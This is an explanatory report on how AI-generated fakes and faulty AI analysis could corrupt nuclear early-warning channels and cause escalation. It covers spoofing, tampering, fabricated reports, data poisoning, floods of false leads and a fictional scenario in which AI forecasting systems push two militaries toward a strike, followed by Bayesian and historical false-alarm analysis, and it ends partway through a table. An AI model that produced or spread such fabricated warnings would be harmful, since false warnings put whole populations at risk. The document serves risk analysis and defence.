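# AI-generated false sensor data and the risk of escalation from fabricated warnings

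## What false sensor data is and how a warning reaches a leader

False sensor data shows something that the sensor did not observe or that did not happen, whether through a fault, a mistake or a deliberate act. It matters most where governments use sensors to decide whether another state is attacking them. Nuclear-armed states watch for missiles with satellites and radar, and they judge a rival's intentions from photographs, intercepted messages and, increasingly, public online material. Armed forces have had to cope with false readings for as long as they have had sensors. Generative models, which are AI systems that produce images, sound, text or signals resembling their training data, are newer. The question is whether these models make it easier to put false data into these channels, and whether a resulting false warning could lead to military escalation.

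An early warning system consists of the satellites, radars and command posts that detect and assess a missile attack. The American system is the main example here because far more is public about it than about any other. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), it is part of a nuclear command network that by some estimates has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and the Department of Defense is now replacing many parts of that network.

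### The sources of warning

The first sign of a missile launch is usually heat. Infrared satellites detect the rocket engine's exhaust and send an alert within seconds, according to Deccan Herald's *A web of sensors*. When Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq in January 2020, warnings from such satellites gave American and allied troops time to reach bunkers. Nobody died, although 110 people later needed treatment for brain injuries, according to Air Force Times' *How the Space Force foiled an Iranian missile attack* (2021).

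Ground radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo. It cannot detect a missile still below the horizon, so it generally picks one up after satellites do, but it can then track the missile through its flight. Gulf Times' *How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* explains that satellites and radar together provide the missile's type, velocity and landing point, among other things.

Other sources work more slowly. An optical satellite image may reveal mobile launchers leaving their garrison. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image of the ground from radar echoes, can do the same at night and through cloud. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and electronic emissions, and open-source intelligence comes from public material such as social media, news and commercial satellite images. All of this goes to the same processing hubs as the infrared and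 radar data, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer for exercises on AI in nuclear command.

The slow sources still matter when a missile seems to be in the air. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study required by the US Congress, describes how analysts judge a warning's accuracy partly by the international situation. An odd signal looks like a fault in a calm week, but more like an attack if officers already believe that a rival is mobilising. Political context is therefore a check on the sensors, but it also allows false information from outside to influence how people interpret data from a working radar.

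### How data comes to be false

Some false data comes from faulty equipment. Chambers and colleagues write that in 1980 a bad computer chip caused the American warning system to display a nonexistent Soviet attack. In other cases the sensor works properly, but people or software misread its data. Geese or turbulence can cause false alarms on radar, and unusual reflections of sunlight can do the same with infrared satellites, according to Scientific American. Such reflections set off the Soviet alarm of 1983. Both kinds of error are unintentional and can happen in calm periods as well as tense ones.

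Unlike an accidental error, a deliberate fabrication is made by someone who wants the false report to succeed and can time it for when the audience is most likely to believe it.

An AI system can also produce false data without anyone intending it. The best-known form is hallucination, in which a model produces false but plausible information. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, list it among the known failings of AI tools, along with vulnerability to attack. Error and deliberate fabrication can be hard to tell apart, because an adversary may corrupt a model's training data to cause mistakes.

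The extent of AI use in warning systems is partly secret, and informed observers have reached different conclusions about it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but thought it was all but certain to enter neighbouring systems. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues considered it highly likely that integration was already under way. By 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force, and in September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence, as Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. Such software sorts signals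 rather than inventing them. If it works, it should reduce false alarms, but it can misclassify signals, and an operator may find it hard to see why.

A person who sets out to deceive can introduce false data at three points, and each calls for a different kind of access.

- Spoofing is sending a false signal so that a working sensor or receiver reports something untrue. The deceiver need not break into anything, but has to be able to reach the sensor with a signal of the right kind, which generally takes equipment and a suitable position.
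- Tampering is altering or inserting data after the sensor has recorded it. This takes access to the networks, computers or people that handle the data. Chambers and colleagues have such a case in mind when they warn that a third party might hack the US missile warning systems and inject false information.
- A fabricated report is a false image, recording or text that someone presents as the product of a sensor, an intercept or a witness. Its maker needs no access to any military system, only a way of putting it before analysts, journalists or leaders. A social media account may be enough.

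Generative models are most relevant to fabricated reports. These models learn statistical patterns from a very large collection of examples and produce new items that share those patterns. They can turn a short written description into a picture that looks like a photograph of a burning airfield, or use a sample of someone's voice to make speech that the person never uttered. Language models can write text in the style of a news agency or a military message, and models trained on satellite images or radar returns can imitate those. Shanahan expects adversaries to use deepfakes, meaning AI-made audio or video of real people, to fabricate statements by leaders in a crisis, and language models to write disinformation that distorts warning indicators or even internal military communications. Unlike a doctored photograph, a generated image may not be based on a real scene, so an investigator may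 have no original to look for.

Access remains the main obstacle to spoofing and tampering. A model that produces realistic data removes only part of the difficulty, because an attacker still needs a way into the radar or secure network.

### From launch to the head of state

A Russian intercontinental missile would take about thirty minutes to reach the United States, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear danger. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* divides the American response to such a launch into four steps: surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment.

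Surveillance starts with satellites. In the Cold War systems that the South Asian magazine Himal described, data on a possible launch reached the command centres within a minute and a half. Operators and software must distinguish a launch from aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examined the rules that US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, issued for this work in 2011 and released in redacted form in 2018. These rules, which may since have been replaced, treat the balance between catching real events and reporting false ones as adjustable, but state that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

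During correlation, staff combine the sensor data with intelligence and work out whether the object's course threatens anyone. Himal estimated that making sense of the data takes about two and a half minutes. By then, about four of the thirty minutes have passed.

At the warning step, duty officers speak to the sensor sites to check whether the information is valid, and they look for a second kind of sensor that has detected the same event. Seeking confirmation from two sensors that work on different physical principles, normally infrared and radar, is called dual phenomenology. Sunlight on a cloud may resemble a rocket plume in infrared satellite data, but it returns no radar echo, while geese return an echo but give off no plume. Public accounts differ on how strict the rule is. The Department of Defense writes that two such sources "help clarify the operational situation", while Chambers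 and colleagues make confirmation a condition for treating a signal as a viable threat, and Saltini and colleagues make it a condition for any alert. Either way, the practice protects well against a fault or illusion in one type of sensor, but less well against false data that enters after the two streams have been combined, because a single error at that point can make the two sensors appear to agree.

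The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, assesses the sensor data and judges how likely it is that an attack is in progress. Officers confer by secure link, at first without the President, and may dismiss the warning as false at that point. In the Cold War sequence Himal described, a Threat Assessment Conference brought in senior commanders while fighters took off, bomber crews started their engines and other crews readied missiles. The President joined only at the next stage, a Missile Attack Conference. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the President today would join an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers, and the head of Strategic Command would explain the options for retaliation.

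The hurry comes from one of those options, launch on warning, which allows a state to retaliate after it has detected an attack but before any warhead lands. American documents often call it launch under attack. Submarines at sea are hard to find and bombers can take off, but missiles in fixed silos cannot move, so a President who waits may lose them. Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that insiders criticised the posture because of the risk of accidental launch, but successive administrations kept it. Chambers and colleagues point out that US policy is not to rely on it. In their view, a President would feel strong pressure to use it only if a massive strike on US nuclear forces seemed likely to succeed, a situation they consider extremely unlikely.

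Checking a warning and deciding how to respond must both fit within the same half hour. One Nuclear Threat Initiative estimate is that launching land-based missiles takes about two minutes and submarine missiles about twelve, which leaves between eighteen and twenty-eight minutes for everything else. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis subtracts the time officers need to detect the attack and rule out a false alarm, and finds that the President has two or three minutes at best.

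A missile launched from nearby leaves far less time to respond. One fired on a low path from a submarine close to the US coast could arrive in about ten minutes. Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003) calculated in *Early Warning in South Asia* that a missile can fly between India and Pakistan in as little as 300 seconds. According to Scientific American, a radar could detect such a missile and determine its course within 110 seconds of launch, which would leave just over three minutes for every later step. American specialists once took eight minutes to establish that a warning was false. The Nuclear Threat Initiative considers it extremely unlikely that news of a launch would reach either prime minister before the missile did. Leaders with so little time to wait for sensors to confirm an attack would probably rely more on signs that come before a launch, such as troop movements, intercepted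 communications and public reports, which are the easiest signs for an outsider to fake.

US regional military commands make a similar trade-off. Hayes describes a doctrine of "assured" warning for short-range missiles, under which commanders put speed first and accept more false reports. An operator must take two actions to release a missile message in peacetime, but the site commander may reduce that to one in a crisis. The regional and national networks are formally separate but use the same infrared satellites, and Hayes fears that an error in a regional war could spread quickly to the national level.

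### Escalation without intent

A false warning can do harm without causing a nuclear launch. In inadvertent escalation, a conflict grows more violent through acts that nobody meant to be escalatory. A government may send up its bombers purely as a defensive precaution, for example, and its rival may take this as preparation for an attack. Saltini and colleagues add that many command posts and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces, a problem called entanglement, so an adversary may be unable to tell which kind of operation it is watching. Chambers and colleagues consider a massive American strike in response to a false warning extremely improbable. They see more danger in a war that has already begun, when officials with little time may misjudge what the enemy has done or means to do.

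A catalytic war is a war between two states that a third party provokes. The third party might be a government that hopes two rivals will weaken each other, or a group with no army of its own. A false warning would be one way to start the war. Someone who forges a video only to embarrass a minister could also help cause a war without wanting one.

No public case includes every step from an AI-made fake to a military strike, so the following sections cover each kind of evidence separately. Past false alarms show how people in the warning chain behaved when they believed the danger might be real, though generative AI played no part in them. Laboratory tests can show that a synthetic image deceives a detector or a viewer, but not that a government would act on it. Recent conflicts provide examples of fakes that reached real audiences, though the fakers' purposes are often unknown. In war games,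 researchers can watch officials and volunteers make decisions under pressure, but the participants know that nobody will die if they are wrong.

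## The argument that fabricated data could cause escalation

A fabricated warning can cause escalation only if five conditions all hold. Each needs its own evidence, because the quality of a fake is weak evidence of how a government would respond to it.

1. Someone makes a convincing fabrication. Tests in which trained analysts or their software mistake generated material for the real thing would support this. Reliable detection would count against it, provided that it works on the kinds of data governments use as well as on pictures from social media.
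2. The fabrication reaches a channel that decision-makers trust. The best support would be a case in which a fake turned up in an intelligence briefing or in a minister's own reading. Evidence that warning centres set public material aside until their own sensors confirm it would point the other way.
3. It survives checking in the time available. An hour of checking is quick if leaders have a day and useless if they have ten minutes. Cases in which a correction came only after officials had reacted support this condition, while cases in which a call to a radar site settled the matter in time weaken it.
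4. Someone acts on it, for instance by raising an alert, dispersing bombers or ordering a strike. To establish this, a historian would need orders, logs or testimony linking the act to the fake, since a nervous government may have had other reasons to move. Leaders who believed a fake and still waited are evidence against it.
5. The other side answers with more force. A rival that raised its own alert in response would be evidence for this, and a rival that issued a denial or did nothing would be evidence against it.

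The chance of the whole sequence is the chance of the first step multiplied by the chance of each later step once the earlier ones have happened. If each of the five steps had a 50 per cent chance, about 3 per cent of attempts would end in escalation. If each had an 80 per cent chance, about 33 per cent would. These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show how sharply the overall chance rises when each step becomes more likely. A crisis raises several of the chances at once, because officials who expect an attack have less time to check and are readier to believe bad news, and their rival is probably just as nervous. A fabricator can also make repeated attempts for little money.

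In 2016, a false news story prompted a veiled nuclear threat. A website called AWD News reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. James Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, recounts the incident in the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*. The escalation was limited to a tweet, which Israel's defence ministry answered by saying the report was false. But a written story was enough to provoke the threat, without any realistic image or recording. Johnson points to research suggesting that people's existing beliefs, more than their gullibility, determine which fakes they accept.

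### The case for concern

Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, worries more about the quantity of forgeries than about a single perfect one. In *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in March 2026, he says that language models generate enormous volumes of text and, increasingly, images and video. They also require far less expertise than older methods, so more people can attempt a forgery. In an extract republished by the Genetic Literacy Project (2026), he describes analysts facing a flood of "plausible but false leads" that they must treat as potentially meaningful. If he is right, a fake can do harm even when experts would eventually reject it, because ruling it out takes time they need for other signals.

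Lin also makes the bolder claim that synthetic content often influences early assessments and crisis briefings more than traditional intelligence does. This would be hard to establish from public evidence, since governments rarely disclose what went into a briefing.

He illustrates the danger with three scenarios: a crisis over Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that triggers a crisis in Europe. The Bulletin's newsletter, reposted by the British anti-nuclear group CND Salisbury (2026), calls them "hypothetical, yet plausible". In *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, Drollette (2026) writes that AI contributes in these scenarios by shaping perceptions, contaminating intelligence and disturbing nuclear signalling, which is how nuclear-armed states show one another what they intend. In the NATO case, a forger might not have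 to invent very much, because an exercise involves real troops and aircraft that a rival's satellites can see. The forger would only have to supply a false reason for their movements, such as a fake recording of a commander discussing an attack, and a second look at the satellite images would not expose the forgery.

In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Foreign Affairs, December 2025), nuclear policy analyst Erin Dumbacher argues that the human who decides whether to launch nuclear weapons can be deceived. She notes that US policy requires a human to make this decision, a common reassurance, and that the American and Chinese presidents endorsed the same principle. In her most extreme scenario, a deepfake convinces the leader of a nuclear state that an enemy's first strike has begun. In another, an AI-supported intelligence platform raises a false alarm about a rival's mobilisation without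 anyone forging data. Detector Media's *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat* summarises her as warning that even a few minutes of misinformation could have irreversible consequences in a nuclear confrontation.

Dumbacher's real examples are a 2022 video in which Ukraine's president seemed to tell Ukrainians to lay down their weapons, and a 2023 fake in which Russia's president seemed to announce full mobilisation. They are good evidence that people make fakes of wartime leaders and that such fakes can spread widely, but neither involves a government mistaking a fake for an attack.

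Johnson (2026), in *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, focuses on AI systems that advise commanders by simulating what an adversary might do next. He expects such systems to make unlikely disasters seem normal, to turn ambiguous behaviour into apparent proof of hostility, and to set off reactions that confirm their own forecasts. In one of his fictional scenarios, set near Taiwan in 2028, an American system combines satellite images, intercepts, social media posts and past Chinese behaviour, and gives an 82 per cent probability of missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa. An intelligence officer suggests that China may only be holding a drill, but the admiral decides there is no time for doubt, and American forces go on alert. A Chinese system then puts the chance of an American strike at 91 per cent, so China mobilises its missile brigades, and the American estimate rises to 95 per cent.

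The officers in this story treat a forecast as though a sensor had observed it, though nobody has forged anything or broken into a network. Because the forecast comes from their own system, it reaches them through a channel they already trust. Johnson does not think this outcome is inevitable. He mentions reports that analytic tools clarified activity at Pakistani bases during a recent crisis with India, which made it less likely that anyone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations.

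In *Converging Risks* (2026), a report that draws on workshops with more than 300 participants, the Federation of American Scientists is particularly concerned with what happens after a government has acted on a mistake. Leaders who have moved forces or publicly blamed a rival may be reluctant to reverse course for fear of looking weak, while the rival responds to what it has seen them do. Even a convincing correction may therefore come too late to calm either side. This is a good reason to think that a false warning could have lasting effects, although the argument rests on an analysis of incentives and not on a record of cases. The Federation also thinks that AI is not yet creating wholly new categories of harm, and that safeguards on nuclear command remain robust in many contexts.

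Scenarios can show that an outcome is conceivable but not how likely it is. An author can decide that the analyst with doubts will lose the argument and that nobody will use the hotline. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable, since one more thing has to happen. Johnson wrote his scenarios with help from ChatGPT and other language models, partly to study how such models portray a crisis, and he acknowledges the criticism that the models' stories favour escalation. The Federation uses its worst cases as stress tests to find where institutions are least prepared, and leaves open how probable those cases are. It finds few if any real cases of AI-supported decisions in or near a nuclear crisis, so there is little to calculate a rate from.

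### The sceptics' case

Matt Korda, a nuclear weapons analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, doubts that fake satellite images are likely to start wars on their own or influence which targets a military attacks. He gave this view in the Federation's *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), after Google had briefly let users of Google Earth generate such images. He expects the images to cause mass panic, confusion, rapid swings in public opinion and a loss of trust in satellite image analysis generally. His doubt about war is reasonable where a government has its own satellites, because it can photograph the site again and a picture on social media does not alter its radar or infrared data.

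The words "on their own" matter because, in the Federation's worst cases, disinformation accompanies a cyber attack or a military operation and changes how people interpret it. Public panic could also put pressure on a government. Johnson warns in his Modern War Institute article that fakes could amplify false alarms among the public at times of tension. A leader facing crowds who believe that an attack has happened may find it hard to wait. A sceptic can reply that public anger doesn't affect the military's own data, so officials can still check a rumour against a reliable source. That reply is persuasive for a crisis that lasts several days, but weaker for India and Pakistan, where a missile could arrive within about five minutes.

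Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, argues that researchers and policymakers have fixed on the wrong danger, namely a machine that launches nuclear weapons. He gives several reasons why no government would allow it:

- An AI system trusted with nuclear decisions would have to resist deliberate manipulation of its input data, which has proved very hard to achieve, and no data from real nuclear wars exists to train it on.
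- American law calls for a human to stay involved in nuclear decisions, and the US and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch.
- Political leaders do not give away their most important decision, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to do so than elected ones.
- A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decision-making.

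This is a strong case against one fear, but it doesn't answer most of the argument about fabricated data, which concerns a human making the decision on false information. Singer himself treats deception as a real risk. He writes that deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and promoted them online. He also worries about hypersonic weapons, which can manoeuvre around sensors and so leave leaders less than ten minutes to decide. Leaders in a hurry tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. He notes that in the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the frantic early days and later discarded them. Less time would also make it easier for a fake to go undetected until the decision is made.

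Singer and Johnson disagree about how people would treat advice from machines. Singer thinks leaders would not blindly follow an AI system against their own judgement. Johnson points to automation bias, people's tendency to defer to an automated recommendation even when they have evidence against it. He cites studies of aviation, medicine and military operations in which users accepted false alarms without checking them against other sources, and he expects the stress of a nuclear crisis to make this worse. Both could be right, because they have different people in mind. A self-confident president may ignore a chatbot but still depend on a summary from analysts who trusted one. Singer's evidence is about who gives the order to launch, and is much less relevant to how staff assemble the information a leader sees.

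### Why someone would fabricate a warning

The fabricator's motive affects how much of the chain has to work. A government that wants a pretext for its own attack is addressing its own public, its allies and neutral states, so it does not have to cause a false alarm in its enemy's warning system. In autumn 2022 Russia alleged that Ukraine was about to set off a dirty bomb, a device that scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. In a Bulletin article that Drollette summarises, Polina Sinovets argues that President Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to promote the claim and to justify in advance a possible Russian nuclear strike. On her reading, the aim was to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while between 20,000 and 30,000 Russian troops withdrew from southern Kherson. If so, the false warning served its purpose as a threat, and better Western sensors would not have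 prevented it.

A fake meant only to distract can be even less convincing. Lin counts "attentional diversions" among the ways to corrupt an information environment, and analysts who reject a false lead after two hours have still lost those two hours. A state preparing a real operation might want to occupy analysts in this way. According to Singer, recent Chinese war games have explored how to "break intelligence", with each side using AI to distort what the other perceives. When deepfakes were new, the Council on Foreign Relations warned that they could be potent instruments of covert action.

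Starting a catalytic war requires much more to go right, because a third party has to deceive or provoke two governments without either discovering its role. During the Cold War, the main fear was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set the United States and the Soviet Union against each other, but no such war happened. Johnson's Modern War Institute article describes modern versions. In one, a state hires hackers to make a fake video of a rival's commanders planning a surprise attack, then leaks it into the AI-assisted intelligence systems of the supposed target. In another, a third party floods social media with false satellite images of mobile missile launchers on the move.

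Johnson also describes how the missile-launcher plot might fail. Detection software might expose the fake images early, or the accused state might reassure its rival through a private channel. He thinks less sophisticated groups probably couldn't attack early warning systems themselves, although he expects AI to make such attacks easier. The plotter would also risk discovery, which could leave it facing two angry nuclear powers, and a nuclear war whose effects might reach it.

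Some fabricators have no strategic aim. Korda notes that people who quickly spread outrageous claims often gain attention and money, sometimes from the same technology companies whose tools generate the fakes. They might post fake imagery of a burning airbase to attract viewers without considering how a foreign government would interpret it. Threats of retaliation would do little to deter someone who does not expect to cause a war. The reward is likely to be greatest during a crisis, when the most people are looking for news and officials have the least time to check it.

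### True warnings dismissed as fake

Fabricated data can also lead people to disbelieve true evidence. The liar's dividend is the advantage someone gains by dismissing true evidence as fake when everyone knows that fakes exist. The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes* gives an example from the 2024 American election, when Donald Trump baselessly accused Kamala Harris's campaign of posting AI-generated pictures of large rally crowds. Korda imagines a military version, in which a government that has bombed a school fabricates a satellite image showing suspicious tunnels beneath the ruins. The image can work without persuading everyone, as long as it makes the real evidence look like one side of a dispute.

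The risk for a warning system is that officials ignore a real attack or notice it too late. The Federation of American Scientists says that analysts may discount real signs of an adversary's activity if they conflict with the analysts' expectations or with an AI model's output. It adds that suspicion alone can have a similar effect. If a state believes that a rival may have corrupted the data behind its intelligence software, it may distrust the results even when nobody has tampered with the data. A rival could encourage that suspicion without being able to corrupt the data.

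Doubt can also weaken the messages that end a crisis. Johnson suggests that an accused state could reassure its rival privately, but he assumes that the rival will accept the message as authentic. A recorded statement from a president, or even a familiar voice on the telephone, is less reassuring once officials know that software can imitate it. Scepticism protects a government from forged threats, but it may also lead officials to reject a genuine promise to stand down.

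If warning staff demand more proof, they will pass on fewer false alarms but will be slower to accept a real one, so stricter standards alone cannot solve the problem. The delay would be most dangerous for a country that relies on missiles in fixed silos.

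## How much a single alarm should be believed

The chance that an alarm is genuine depends on the sensor's accuracy and on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. The second factor, which statisticians call the base rate, is easy to overlook. If an event is rare enough, even a very accurate sensor will produce more false alarms than true ones. *The False Alarm Conundrum* illustrates this with a smartwatch that checks for irregular heartbeats. Apple claims that the watch identifies 97 per cent of cases, but it also monitors every wearer without the condition, and any of them can receive a false alarm.

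Bayes' rule is the formula for combining the base rate with the sensor's accuracy. It divides the chance of a true alarm by the chance of any alarm, true or false. The numbers in the following example are illustrative and do not describe a real warning system. Suppose that the chance of an attack in a given period is 1 in 10,000, that a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks, and that the chance of a false alarm in the period is 1 in 1,000. After one alarm, the chance of an attack is:

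(0.99 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.09, or 9 per cent.

Out of 10 million such periods, an attack occurs in 1,000, and the sensor detects 990 of those attacks. In the other 9,999,000, it gives 9,999 false alarms. About ten out of every eleven alarms are therefore false, even though the sensor misses only one attack in a hundred.

### What a second sensor adds

If a second sensor has the same error rates and the two make their mistakes independently, both detect the attack in about 980 of the 1,000 cases (0.99 × 0.99). Both give a false alarm in one period in a million (0.001 × 0.001), or about 10 times in all. A double alarm therefore means a 99 per cent chance of attack.

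If the second sensor is working and detects nothing, the chance of an attack falls from 9 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, because the sensor would rarely miss a real attack. During a false warning in 1979, American radar sites reported no sign of an attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

Finally, suppose there is a 1 in 2,000 chance in each period that someone fabricates an attack that shows up on both sensors. This adds about 5,000 false double alarms to the 10 that happen by accident, and the chance that a double alarm is real drops to 16 per cent.

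| Evidence | True alarms | False alarms | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors | 980 | 10 | 99% |
| Two sensors that one fabrication can reach | 980 | about 5,010 | 16% |

In this example, fabrication is only half as common as an ordinary false alarm from one sensor, but it greatly weakens the evidence because a single event makes both sensors wrong at once. Another sensor's agreement adds evidence only to the extent that its errors are independent of the others'. If a third sensor also raised the alarm, the probability that the warning is real would stay at about 16 per cent if the same fabrication could reach that sensor, but would rise above 99 per cent if it could not.

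Engineers knew long before generative AI that a single cause could make several sensors fail together. *Is There a Ghost in the Machine?* (2018) summarises a 1987 analysis by Carter, who thought it very unlikely that redundant sensors would give false information on the same day unless they shared a way of failing.

The 1 in 2,000 figure may be far too high for an infrared satellite and a radar, because a deceiver without access to the network that combines their data would have to produce two different false signals that agree on place and time. A deceiver can fool several public sources at once much more easily. Ten news sites that repeat one fake photograph provide no more evidence than the first site did, even though they look like ten confirmations.

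### How a crisis changes the calculation

In a crisis, officials may reasonably think an attack is more likely before any sensor detects one. If they put the chance at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, one alarm from the same sensor raises it to 91 per cent. In 1979, by contrast, tension was low and officers were sceptical from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

Under Bayes' rule, an officer who already fears an attack is right to believe an alarm more readily, provided that the starting estimate of the chance of attack is sound. But nobody can get that estimate by counting past nuclear attacks. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck warn in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* that such probabilities may be fuzzy because the evidence behind them is thin. In the example, the chance of a real attack after one alarm is 9 per cent. It would be 50 per cent if the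 starting chance were ten times higher, and 1 per cent if the starting chance were ten times lower.

A fabricator can exploit this by making officials think that war is close, without deceiving any sensor. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes the nuclear command expert Bruce Blair, who wrote that during the Cold War NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radar and strategic intelligence. Any two of the three could justify a high-confidence warning. Blair feared that heightened tension and one false sensor alarm might therefore be enough. By the same logic, forged intelligence could have served as one of the two sources.

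Blair also reported that NORAD worried about sabotage and, in a nuclear crisis, would treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack. Officers therefore had to distinguish a failed radar from a working one that detected nothing, because only the second was reassuring.

Fabrication is probably more likely in a crisis too. If the chance of attack rises to 1 in 100 and the chance of a fabrication that reaches both sensors rises to 1 in 20, a hundredfold increase in each, a double alarm means a 17 per cent chance of attack, about the same as in calm times. An officer who raised only the estimate for attack would put that chance at 95 per cent.

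### The cost of waiting for confirmation

Requiring a second alarm also means missing more real attacks. In the example, one sensor misses 1 per cent of attacks. Requiring alarms from two sensors raises the share missed to 2 per cent, and requiring three raises it to 3 per cent.

Confirmation takes time as well. In a 1985 master's thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, US Navy lieutenant Marsh estimated that a second type of sensor would detect a missile between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch. The President would then have roughly 14 to 21 minutes to decide if the missile was a land-based intercontinental one, much longer than Lewis's estimate of two or three minutes at best. If it came from a nearby submarine, the President would have 2.5 minutes in the better case and none in the worse one.

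How long to wait also depends on what the warning is for. A 9 per cent chance of attack is a good reason to wake a commander but a very poor reason to launch missiles, which cannot be recalled. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) modelled an intelligence analyst who must either alert a leader now or wait for more evidence. At each step the analyst updates the chance of an attack, estimates how the crisis might develop, and weighs the harm of a false alert against the harm of a warning that arrives too late for the planned response. They applied the model to Pearl Harbor in 1941 and concluded that a warning could have been valuable even though each possible attack had a fairly low probability, because the consequences were so severe.

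### How often alarms occurred

After false alerts in June 1980, senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the US warning system. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) counts Missile Display Conferences, the first and lowest level of discussion among duty officers. It separates routine conferences from those that officers called to evaluate a possible threat to North America.

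| Period | Routine conferences | Conferences on possible threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 |

The routine conferences came from real physical events that the sensors picked up, or from changes to the sensors. Equipment also transmitted false information, perhaps two or three times a year by NORAD's estimate, but it had kept no records of this before June 1980.

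The 147 conferences on possible threats amount to nearly two a week. If the chance of an attack on any day were 1 in 10,000, officers would hold about 2,700 such conferences for every attack. A low-level alarm was therefore very weak evidence, and the staff's main job was to dismiss it. They called only four Threat Assessment Conferences, the next level up, in 1979 and the first half of 1980. They had never called a Missile Attack Conference, the level that would bring in the President.

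These figures suggest that the system can filter out accidental alarms in peacetime. They are much weaker evidence of how it would perform in a crisis or against false data designed to pass the filter.

### Models of accidental nuclear war

In the 1980s several researchers used NORAD's counts to estimate the risk of accidental war. Linn Sennott, a mathematician at Illinois State University, and Brian Crissey built a computer simulation and a model based on queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. According to Marsh, they treated each conference on a possible threat as a false alarm that takes some time to resolve. In their model, war begins if an alarm is still unresolved when leaders must use their missiles or lose them. In *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986), Wallace, Crissey and Sennott concluded that if the superpowers adopted launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would have about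 a 50 per cent chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

Such a high figure is possible because there were so many alarms. NORAD held 255 conferences on possible threats in 1983, or about 21 in an average month. If each had a 3 per cent chance of lasting too long, there would be a 47 per cent chance of at least one doing so in a month. Marsh objected that Sennott and Crissey were not counting what NORAD considered false alarms, and that they had largely ignored the officers who could stop the process. She attributed the rise in conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new rules about when to call one.

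Sennott also wrote a 1988 essay called *Overlapping False Alarms*. An overlap is dangerous because two mistaken alarms may appear to confirm each other. Marsh had already estimated how often this might happen, assuming that serious false alarms occurred independently and at random, averaging one a year. The chance that a second alarm would follow within 27 minutes is 27 divided by the number of minutes in a year, or 0.000051. On average, that would happen once in about 19,467 years. Under launch on warning, where a single unconfirmed alarm might be enough to trigger a launch, Marsh's minimum waiting time was one year.

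The very long wait between matching false alarms assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. A common cause that produced matching false alarms once a century would cut the wait to about a hundred years, however reliable each sensor was. Marsh left sabotage and human error out of the analysis, and both can be common causes.

Barrett and colleagues used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that can lead to a failure, which engineers also use for nuclear power plants. In their tree, an inadvertent nuclear war requires a false sign of attack, a failure to dismiss it and a decision by leaders to launch. They ran the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing the inputs at random from ranges they had chosen. They relied on Martin Hellman for the chance of a crisis. He has argued that even crude estimates of the risk of nuclear war are useful.

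| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a US-Russian crisis | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | Hellman's count of one to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Conferences on possible threats | 43 to 255 a year | NORAD counts, 1977 to 1983 |
| Average time to resolve an alarm | 1 to 6 minutes | Earlier models, including Sennott's |
| Chance that leaders launch on a serious false alarm in a crisis | 0 to 100%, all values equally likely | No historical case |

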